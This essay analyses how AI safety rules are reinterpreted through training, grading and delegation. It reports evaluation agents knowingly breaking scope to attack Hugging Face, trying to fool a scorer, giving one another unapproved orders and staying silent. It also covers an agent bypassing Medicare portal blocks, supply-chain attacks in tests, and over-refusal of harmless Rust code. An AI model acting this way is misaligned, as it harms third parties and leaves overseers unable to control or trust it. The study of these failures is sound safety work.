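The last controller to carry out an AI company's safety order is often a model. The company writes rules for the model, training is supposed to make it follow them, and users add their own instructions. The model may then hand part of the job to another model.

In a hypothetical example, an AI company includes the rule "act only on systems you are authorised to use" in its model specification, the document that describes how its models should behave. A retailer uses an agent built on one of these models to look for security weaknesses in its online shop. The shop takes payments through another company's service, and the agent finds a working password for that service among the shop's files.

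The people who wrote the rule would not want the agent to use the password, because the retailer cannot give permission to attack somebody else's computers. But the retailer has an account with the payment service, and the password works. If "authorised" means "able to log in", the rule allows the agent to use the password.

### From the specification to the sub-agent

The rule passes through several steps before it affects what the agent does with the password.

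| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How the rule can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The company's wish to protect outsiders | The written rule | Its authors don't state who can give authorisation |
| Training examples | The rule | Practice tasks, some with sample answers | The examples involve obvious strangers, such as a bank, and never a supplier |
| Grading | The rule and the model's attempt at a task | A score | One grader accepts a working password as permission and another doesn't |
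| Reward | A large number of scores | An adjusted model | The model becomes more likely to do whatever scored well |
| Task prompt | The adjusted model and the retailer's instructions | A plan | The retailer asks for a test of "the whole checkout", which includes the payment service |
| Delegation | Part of the plan | Instructions for a second agent, or sub-agent | The first agent passes on the password but not the limits |

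In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, graders (who may be people or other models) score the attempts, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores contain none of a rule's wording, but developers can also train the model on the rule's text or put that text in its prompt.

This makes a changed order harder to trace than it was at the chemical plant, where an analyst could compare the order as issued, as received and as passed on. An analyst can read the specification, the prompt and the instructions to the sub-agent, but not the version of the rule that the model learned from its scores.

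The reward step can reverse a rule even when every grader understands it. Suppose a practice task has no permitted solution, so a model that keeps to the rule always scores 0. A model that breaks the rule finds an answer 30 per cent of the time, and that answer scores 1 unless the grader notices the breach. The grader notices a fifth of all breaches and scores each of those −1. Breaking the rule then scores 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.04 on average, slightly more than keeping it, so training encourages breaches. If the grader noticed a quarter of them, the average would be 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 = −0.025, and training would discourage them.

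On a task the model can solve honestly 60 per cent of the time, keeping the rule scores 0.6, much more than breaking it. Training on a mixture of such tasks could therefore produce a model that follows the rule in ordinary work but breaks it when stuck.

### How far models and graders disagree

Graders also have to interpret a rule the same way for a model to learn it from their scores. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, using OpenAI's model specification, which they describe as the only detailed one publicly available.

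They started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had three models write requests where no answer could fully serve both values. The models also wrote variants of each request in which the user leaned towards one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 usable scenarios. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

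Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Zhang and colleagues then scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposed a value) to 6 (strongly favoured it). They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores and counted 1.5 or more as high. Six models scoring 1 and six scoring 4 would just reach 1.5. Of about 300,000 varied scenarios, more than 70,000 showed substantial divergence across most of the models.

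Some of that divergence must come from the companies wanting different things, so the five OpenAI models, which share a specification, are a better test of how one document works. Three models from different companies graded the OpenAI models' answers against that specification. A majority of the graders found fault with all five answers in 9.7 per cent of the scenarios where the OpenAI models differed most, compared with 0.7 per cent of those where they differed little.

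Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of a problem in the specification. If five different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could have satisfied them. In their example, a user asks for risky information that might have a legitimate research use, so supplying it breaks safety rules and refusing breaks the rule to "assume best intentions". Their interpretation seems right for the examples they read closely, but a clear rule that training had failed to teach any of the five models would produce the same statistic.

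The graders also disagreed with each other. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent as breaking the specification or possibly doing so, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5 per cent and OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5 per cent. Pairs of graders agreed on 72 per cent of answers on average, but graders who each flagged 40 per cent of answers at random would agree on 52 per cent (0.4² + 0.6²). Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (72 − 52)/(100 − 52), or about 0.42.

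In one disputed case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One grader accepted the answer because everything in it was true. Another rejected it as inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. A rule requiring factual accuracy does not determine which grader is right, much as a rule about authorised systems does not determine what to do with the retailer's password.

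A majority vote hides such disputes from anyone using the scores. When Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as faulty if any grader flagged it, the share of high-disagreement scenarios in which all five models failed rose from 9.7 to 49.4 per cent. They think people would also find the wording open to interpretation, so replacing the model graders with human raters might not help much.

The requests were designed to force conflicts, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use, and developers have since replaced most of the models. The study also found that some models had apparently learned too broad a rule. When a user asked for code with "unsafe" types, a standard feature of the programming language Rust, some of the larger models refused, while smaller versions recognised the request as harmless. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extra safety training may have caused the refusals.

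### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had a rule about scope much like the one in the retailer example. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a program using one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

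About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a service that supplied them with software, and about 700 went on to join the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two members of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and a colleague from Redwood Research wrote the report after six days at OpenAI. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

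The order reached the agents. According to METR, the instructions made clear that an agent should use only the specified weakness, and the agents discussed this limit at length in their written reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, reasoning that the task was impossible and that other agents were doing the same ("peers doing it").

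The agents lacked the system prompt used in OpenAI's public products, a set of standing instructions that encourages models to stay within bounds. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a test the company built afterwards. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into out-of-scope systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the production prompt. OpenAI also changed the software around the model, so the prompt may not account for the whole drop. Still, the result suggests that a model can understand a limit and yet keep to it far more often when other instructions reinforce it.

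The agents also recognised that the attack was not part of the job. METR, which could read their reasoning, found agents that acknowledged the behaviour was unintended and none that had decided it was intended. It based this finding on 10 to 30 transcripts at a time, which it searched using AI. Fortune (2026), by contrast, reported in July that the models might not have considered their work cheating.

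The agents also wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check. Many agents already had a way to work out the hidden data, and METR thinks they could have passed the test simply by submitting it. Partly because of their false belief, they instead spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. This search led them to Hugging Face, another company, which they attacked.

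METR had AI agents tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
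| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly after the scorer, and about 30 were mainly after solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's report instead emphasises agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR did not check the motive tags closely and considers the two motives hard to separate, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks.

### What training had rewarded

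A competing aim learned in training explains more of the behaviour than a lost order or a mistake about scope. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had rewarded similar conduct. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular "updated" time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights over the machine, changed the time from there, and received a positive reward.

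OpenAI found that this sort of out-of-bounds probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. Agents had also learned to leave notes for one another in shared systems. One early note, from May, only asked for a missing file. OpenAI believes the note-leaving came from training with an official collaboration tool, where cooperating with other agents is useful.

The incident also followed the pattern in the reward calculation, because breaches were concentrated on tasks with no honest route to success. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators consider 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks impossible, which is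 more than the 22 per cent that went unsolved. If both figures are right, models had already obtained correct answers to dozens of impossible tasks by some unintended route.

This evidence doesn't isolate the cause. The model could have probed more because it was becoming more capable generally, and METR did not investigate training, so OpenAI's account of it is the only one. But OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate its own part in the problem. OpenAI also points out that the line is hard to draw in training, since users often want the model to find a shortcut.

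The agents were more like the Koebel brothers at Walkerton than like the Black Hawk crews. They had received and understood the requirement, but they put their effort into appearing to meet it.

### Orders from other agents

Once the agents could communicate, they began giving one another orders that nobody at OpenAI had approved. METR notes that the agents receiving these orders may have taken them for instructions. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number that OpenAI redacted, sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE, often through intermediaries that had passed on part of a larger job.

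The agents developed conventions such as HOLD and VETO to keep out of one another's way, and they came to treat an action as authorised if no other agent had blocked it. One agent that found credentials for a cloud computing service reasoned that no hold was in force and that nothing on the message board forbade using them. It did not consider whether the service's owner would have allowed it. Another agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none replied.

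The conventions sometimes held an agent back. In one case, two agents were using a computer that agents had broken into. One considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset and put the idea to the board. The other vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security), and the first agent complied.

The agents also could not always tell where an order came from. After one accidentally posted under another's name, several adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who sent a message. At least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature shows only which agent sent an order, and gives that agent no authority over Hugging Face's computers.

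An analyst using Thomas's model of a controller would record these messages as "other inputs". A diagram with a single arrow from OpenAI to each agent would leave out many of the orders the agents acted on.

These agents were improvising, so the incident is poor evidence about how reliably limits are passed on in ordinary delegation, where a model writes instructions for sub-agents through an official tool. Williamson's multiplication gives some reason for concern. If each of four limits has a 95 per cent chance of being kept at each hand-over, all four remain after three hand-overs only 54 per cent of the time (0.95¹²). But a sub-agent may follow a limit that nobody passed on, because its own training covered it.

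Summaries can drop a limit too, as METR found in its own work. It had about 1,300 very long transcripts and little time, so it had GPT-5.6 Sol read and summarise most of them. One transcript showed an agent submitting a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description, but the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second analysis agent check the summary. That agent replied that the summary might, if anything, have overstated the problem, partly because the agent that submitted the change had approval from the message board. The new meaning of "authorised" had thus reached the analysis written for the investigators, though METR had no specific evidence that either analysis agent was misleading it on purpose.

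An agent on a long task may also have to continue from a summary of its own earlier work. If the summary records that a colleague approved the use of a password but omits that only the password's owner could approve it, the agent may never see that limit again.

### Tests of a newer model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after the incident. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's figures, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. In a safety overview, OpenAI also described Astra as less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

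In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), however, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Both findings can be true. A model may learn to leave one kind of target alone without learning the general rule, just as the model in the retailer example might leave banks alone but not payment services. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. How much a score of 0 per cent shows also depends on the number of attempts. If a model stays within bounds in 100 independent runs, its true rate of breaches could still be about 3 per cent.

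It is harder to say why Astra went out of bounds in AISI's simulations. The rates alone do not show whether the model missed a limit or understood it and ignored it. A model that suspects the victims in a simulation are imaginary may also do things it would not do to real ones. It would then be acting on a correct belief about the situation.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous, and another of AISI's exercises shows how it could arise. AISI ran seven models through simulated networks 122 times in total, and some agents acted against real targets on the open internet. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity. The programmer Simon Willison called the outcome "entirely unsurprising" in those conditions. An agent that has been told to attack a practice network and has internet access could mistake the internet for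 part of the exercise. A wrong belief about scope is therefore more plausible here than at Hugging Face, where the agents wrote that they knew they were acting out of scope.

### Whether models have goals

Saying that training gave the agents a competing aim assumes that a model can have aims. STAMP's goal condition is weak enough that even a thermostat meets it. The ExploitGym agents meet it easily, since they tried another route to a passing score when one was closed, and some kept trying for days.

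A sceptic can reply that nobody can point to a goal inside a model the way they can read a thermostat's setpoint and turn it down. The agents' apparent goal also depended heavily on their circumstances, if a different prompt and software could cut the behaviour a hundredfold. And the agents did not pursue it very coherently. METR found that they often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them. Some did not act as if they wanted only to pass their own task. They gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for others, and one of them reasoned, "We should obey collective."

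People's priorities also shift with circumstances, and analysts still find it useful to write down what a plant manager wants. In STAMP, an analyst should name a controller's goal if doing so helps to predict what the controller will do with an order. The goal "get a passing score by any available means" correctly predicts that breaches will cluster around impossible tasks, but not the self-sacrifice. It is therefore worth naming, provided the analyst treats it as a guess and checks it against behaviour under several different sets of instructions.

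*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, published in December 2025, includes a scenario in which an AI system has different goals from those its designer intended and complies with control actions only when they don't interfere with its own goals. The paper classifies this as a failure in the human controller's process model, because the supervisor wrongly assumed that the system had the intended goals. An analyst can record that error without settling what goes on inside the AI system.

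This works because the paper places the AI in the controlled process, under a human controller. Its detailed analysis leaves out the layers of management above that controller. It also leaves out interactions among several agents, and the Hugging Face incident involved a great deal of such interaction.

### The comparison with a chief executive

The same paper compares controlling a very capable AI with running a company. It argues that analysts have already used STPA on systems in which a weaker intelligence controls a stronger one, since a chief executive directs thousands of people who together can do far more than she can. People and AI models also both run on large neural networks that outsiders cannot easily read, and both can deceive.

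This argument supports trying the method on AI, but the paper does not claim that AI will be as manageable as a workforce. It concedes that AI may differ fundamentally from people in its speed, how hard it optimises and how far it can scale up deception. It calls controlling a superintelligent AI a different challenge from controlling an organisation, and leaves open whether its framework would apply.

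The comparison also leaves out why a chief executive doesn't have to understand everything her staff do. They are different people, and they can obstruct one another. An auditor may have her own career to protect, an engineer may refuse to sign, and somebody may call the regulator. The agents at Hugging Face varied much less, since nearly all of them ran on one model. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it.

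None of the 700 attackers reported it. METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human. If each attacker had independently had a 1 per cent chance of raising the alarm, the chance of at least one doing so would have been 99.9 per cent. Either the individual chance was far smaller than that, or a common cause kept the agents silent.

The people in an organisation can also all stay silent, but part of the difference here was due to the control structure. Some agents reasoned that they had no user to notify and no way to report what they had found, whereas an employee who discovers a crime at work can at least phone someone to report it.

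## Finding and correcting a changed order

A superior can correct a changed order only after learning of the change, often from the people who made it. No control system performs better than its measuring channel, so the quality of their reports limits everything else she can do. Leveson gives the example of an explosion in a US Air Force system. An operator sent a command to open a relief valve, and two lights on the control board came on, one for the valve's position and one to show that it was open. But the valve had stayed shut. The designers had wired the lights to detect the signal at the valve, so the lights showed only that the operator had pressed the button.

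A second relief valve was available for this situation, but the operator left it closed because he believed the first had opened. An extensive safety analysis had rated the failure of both valves together as unlikely, but it did not cover wiring mistakes. False feedback can thus keep operators from using a working backup. The false valve signal at Three Mile Island came from a similar flaw, and it led the operators to believe that a valve stuck open was closed.

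A head office can count published policies or completed training courses to confirm that it issued an order and that people received it, but it needs a separate measurement to find out what they then did.

### Measuring the result independently

The best remedy is to measure the outcome through a channel that the person carrying out the order doesn't control. In June 1980, American command headquarters received warnings of a major nuclear attack, and the military prepared to retaliate. Officers checked the warning sensors directly, found that they had detected no missiles, and cancelled the alert. Three days later it happened again. The warnings came from a faulty chip in equipment that sent routine test messages. Each message should have reported 000 missiles, but the chip had turned some of the zeros into twos. Leveson notes that the officers could not have found the error if the computer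 had been their only source of information about the sensors.

A second channel may fail together with the first. When an engine broke away from the wing of a DC-10, the damage also disabled warnings that might have helped the crew save the aircraft. An audit has a similar weakness when the auditor relies on the company for evidence.

A problem can also take a long time to show up in outcomes. The chemical plant with the leaking pump could go months without a fire while the pump stayed connected, so the operations director would do better to have someone check whether the pump can start.

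Too many measurements also cause trouble. A shift supervisor from Three Mile Island testified that the control room never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. During the accident more than a hundred were lit, and the computer printouts ran hours behind events.

The Walkerton inquiry judged that automatic chlorine monitors, which would not have depended on the falsified records, would have prevented the outbreak there. This judgement is the closest thing to an evaluation of independent measurement in the cases so far.

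### Stating the purpose and hearing the plan back

The director could also have given the plant manager a reason and a priority: "Isolate the pump because its seal will spray hot oil, and phone me if you think the reactor can't do without it." This would have revealed his reading of "out of service" and the conflict with the standing instruction. Such an explanation would help less with a subordinate who understands the purpose but prefers another goal. Repeating a limit may still help then, as the production prompt seems to have done with OpenAI's models.

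Asking a subordinate to explain his plan tests whether he has understood. Shattuck, in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, sets out a training method that also tests how he would handle events the plan did not foresee:

1. The commander writes an order and briefs it to the subordinate commanders, who write their own orders and brief them back.
2. The executive officer (the commander's deputy) writes three to five situation reports. In each, something has blocked the mission, or it has succeeded unexpectedly, but the commander's intent can still guide a decision.
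3. The commander reasons aloud on video about what each subordinate should do.
4. Each subordinate separately does the same about his own decision.
5. They watch the recordings together, and the executive officer helps them find where their reasoning differs.

In the last and most important step, Shattuck tells the executive officer to check more than whether the actions match. The officer might look, for example, at whether someone relies too heavily on written orders or understands a tactic differently. This check would catch coincidental matches like those in Shattuck's earlier study.

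Shattuck expects the method to improve understanding "dramatically" in a unit with a healthy command climate. His study cannot confirm this because nobody in it received the training, and the evaluation by Orvis and colleagues cannot because it had no comparison group. The method also depends on honest answers. If the ministry had asked Stan Koebel what he would do about a low chlorine reading, he could have given the right answer, as he did in his letters.

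Confirmation can also become a habit. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. Its operators originally entered each patient's treatment settings twice, once beside the patient and once at the console. After they complained, the designers let them confirm the settings by pressing the return key. According to Leveson, they soon pressed it the required number of times without checking carefully. A subordinate can likewise say "understood" without thinking about a plan, but explaining it in his own words at least requires him to think about it.

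### Recording assumptions

Sometimes everyone follows an order correctly after the reason for it no longer applies. The designers of early pacemakers assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. The safety analysis stopped being valid when doctors began implanting pacemakers in children. Leveson therefore wants engineers to record the assumptions behind each constraint where others can find them, and to use them in later audits.

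In the tank case, the safety procedure could have included the assumption that the air would not change between the test and the entry. A supervisor reading this at two in the afternoon would have had a reason to test again. But a written assumption helps only if somebody checks whether it still holds, and people can't write down assumptions they don't know they are making. Leveson supports the practice with accidents in which assumptions no longer held. These cases show why a record is useful, but not how often one would have prevented the accident.

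Harel (2026), in *STPD*, proposes that systems check their assumptions while they run. One of his examples is a friendly-fire accident near Kandahar in 2001. Changing a GPS unit's battery reset the unit and replaced the target's position with the unit's own. Under Harel's scheme, the unit's mode would have to match the task in progress, and a mismatch would suspend normal operation until the two agreed. His argument is conceptual, and he acknowledges that the extra checks make a system more complex and give its parts more to coordinate.

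### Reports that an order cannot be carried out

The people carrying out an order may be the first to discover that it is unsafe or impossible. They need a way to report this, and their superior should not assume that all is well because no one has reported a problem.

Leveson describes an air traffic controller who took over a sector after a shift change. She gave an aircraft an instruction, got no reply, and assumed it had already switched to the next sector's radio frequency. Her colleague had not mentioned the aircraft in the handover briefing, which seemed to confirm this. The next sector's controller was supposed to call if an aircraft failed to check in, and no call came. She took the lack of a reply, a mention or a call as evidence that someone else was talking to the aircraft, but nobody was in contact with it.

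A superior can avoid this by requiring a definite answer, either "done" or "cannot do it, because". This reveals missing resources and open conflicts, but not changes that the subordinate hasn't noticed making or wants to hide. People also stop reporting problems if their superiors punish them for it. Even with a good reporting channel, the agents that attacked Hugging Face might not have reported anything, since so few of them considered alerting a human.

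When a report does arrive, the superior can supply what is missing, clarify the order, change it or withdraw it. A correction can fail on its way down like any other order, and the old order may still be in force. During a test of a B-1A bomber, an engineer in the cockpit commanded a weapons bay door to close while a mechanic was working on it. The mechanic had set a device that held the door open, so nothing happened. Several hours later, when the work was finished, someone removed the device. The command was still active, so the door closed and killed a worker. An order that people cannot carry out now should expire, or somebody should cancel it explicitly.

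### Limits that leave no choice

Engineers can sometimes remove the need for an order. One of Leveson's examples is a high-voltage source behind a door. A controller could detect that the door was open and command the power to switch off, but the sensor, the controller or the switch might fail. If the designers run the circuit through the door itself, opening the door breaks the circuit without a command that somebody could lose or reinterpret.

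Such limits work well against both misunderstanding and bad faith. They fail when they disrupt work so much that people bypass them. The designers of one automated factory expected its robots to be so reliable that staff would rarely need to go near them, so they made powering down the whole plant the only safe way to enter. But the robots broke down several times a shift. Shutting down the plant each time hurt production so much that workers began going in with the power on, and a robot killed one of them.

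A limit that people can override needs an indicator that shows when it is overridden. Leveson describes a NASA launch control system, still in design, in which an operator could turn off alarms temporarily but the display did not show that they were off. An operator starting the next shift would have taken the lack of alarms to mean that the system was safe.

### Control and adaptation

Tighter orders leave less room for reinterpretation, but also less for the adaptations that make a bad order safe. How tight to make an order depends on how many bad cases staff would recognise and how often they would depart from the order when it was right. Suppose a company's order is right in 980 of 1,000 situations and dangerous in the other 20. If staff always follow it, there are 20 dangerous outcomes. If they have latitude, they may recognise and avoid 15 of those 20, but also depart from the order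 in some cases where it was right.

| Wrongful departures, out of 980 | Dangerous outcomes with latitude | Dangerous outcomes without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 15 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 35 | 20 |

Latitude is worth having here only if staff wrongly depart from the order fewer than 15 times, or about 1.5 per cent of the time. The calculation treats all the outcomes as equally bad, which they seldom are, and few organisations know any of these numbers. Still, it shows that better training and information can make latitude safer, and that less latitude is justified when orders are rarely wrong.

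People who work under such orders can face what Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, calls the "Following Procedures Dilemma". Investigators blame them for breaking a procedure if they adapt it and something goes wrong, and for being inflexible if they stick to it and it turns out to be wrong.

Safety researchers disagree about how much engineers already value adaptation. Erik Hollnagel argues that safety depends on people varying what they do and that the usual approach tries to suppress this. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) replies that engineers keep people in systems because of their variability. If a procedure could cover everything an operator had to do, she writes, engineers would automate the job. She also defends procedures, because pilots in an emergency have no time to reason from first principles. Her reply is openly hostile and draws heavily on her forty years in the field, so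 it is better evidence about good engineering practice than about the average workplace. Both agree that somebody has to be able to depart from the plan, and Leveson adds that the rest of the system must be designed to make that possible.

One way to ease the trade-off is to let lower-level controllers depart from orders in only one direction. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing but cannot order a pilot to land. This works because going around again is nearly always safe when there is little other traffic. It may not be safe at a busy airport, and aircraft that abandoned a landing have come too close to others taking off from a crossing runway. Similarly, permission to "err on the safe side" would not have told the plant manager what to do, because neither running the leaking pump nor isolating it was clearly safe.

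An AI agent doing research is usually in a position more like the sailor's. If a website refuses it access, the agent can stop, and at worst its report will be missing a figure. A developer can therefore let the agent stop whenever it is unsure and forbid it to work around a refusal.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine tried to get statistics from a portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said blocks were "telling the AI agent, 'no'" and that the agent found a way around them. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

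In November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the breach. The dates in this table come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and are in Australian time, so the access is dated 19 June rather than 18 June.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has a record of the breach |
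| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a government mailbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | The government makes it public |

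Albanese criticised OpenAI for waiting until September to notify the government, a delay of at least 29 days. Before that, the evidence had sat in OpenAI's own logs for up to 54 days, apparently unread. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted a search of past runs. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*, the search covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine. The company had a measuring channel, but it ran far behind events, like the printouts at Three Mile Island.

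Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had not detected the breach, and that Albanese said the investigation would also examine why.

The warning also lost urgency on its way up. OpenAI's email stated plainly that one of its models had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password. But it went to a mailbox for reports of security flaws, and Services Australia handled it as a flaw report. Staff were supposed to check the mailbox daily, but they found the email about 35 hours after it was sent. They began validating it after the weekend and rated the incident "low" in impact. That rating was defensible as a measure of how much data had leaked, but it did not reflect the unusual fact that an AI company's agent had broken into a government system without anyone asking it to. Services Australia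 did make one independent check by searching its own logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI had reported.

If OpenAI had sent its email on 12 August and the agency had taken the same five days, the portal would have been offline by 17 August instead of 15 September. Faster notification would not have affected the 54 days before that.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that OpenAI has since apologised and announced a task force with independent Australian experts that will focus on notification and coordination. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also promised more monitoring during training and a review of agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI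 contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

Nine days later another executive, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI notifies an organisation immediately "when we're confident that we've identified something". Both statements can be true, since a company may be confident that a breach happened and still know little about it. But the company decides when it is confident, so "immediately" means little. Lehane did not commit to a deadline and said that governments should set their own. A government that does so will need to define which event starts the deadline period, such as an employee or a monitoring program first flagging a possible breach.

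### Evaluators and auditors inside AI companies

Outsiders could learn more if they did not have to wait for a company to email them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding independent evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

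An embedded evaluator could compare a safety order as the company's leaders issued it with the instructions that reached a contractor or a model, and with what the model then did. METR's short visit to OpenAI suggests why such access is useful, since no published framework could have shown that agents knowingly went out of scope. An evaluator who stayed for months would have more time than METR did, but also far more material to review. The evaluator would need access to training runs and internal models, since the agent in the Medicare case was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models.

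An auditor usually sees less of the daily work and more of the company's procedures. The voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed the same month covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor who reports to the board can tell a company's leaders that their order has changed on the way down, but a regulator learns of the change only if somebody passes on the findings. An audit law, such as Illinois's, can make the audit mandatory, but what a regulator can observe still depends on which records the auditor may examine and who receives the results.

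In the Medicare case, an audit before June might have found that nobody was reading the logs of internal agents promptly, but only if the auditor had tested this. For example, the auditor could have planted a harmless, simulated breach in the logs and timed how long OpenAI took to find it. An auditor who asked only whether the company had a monitoring policy would not have learned whether anyone was following it.
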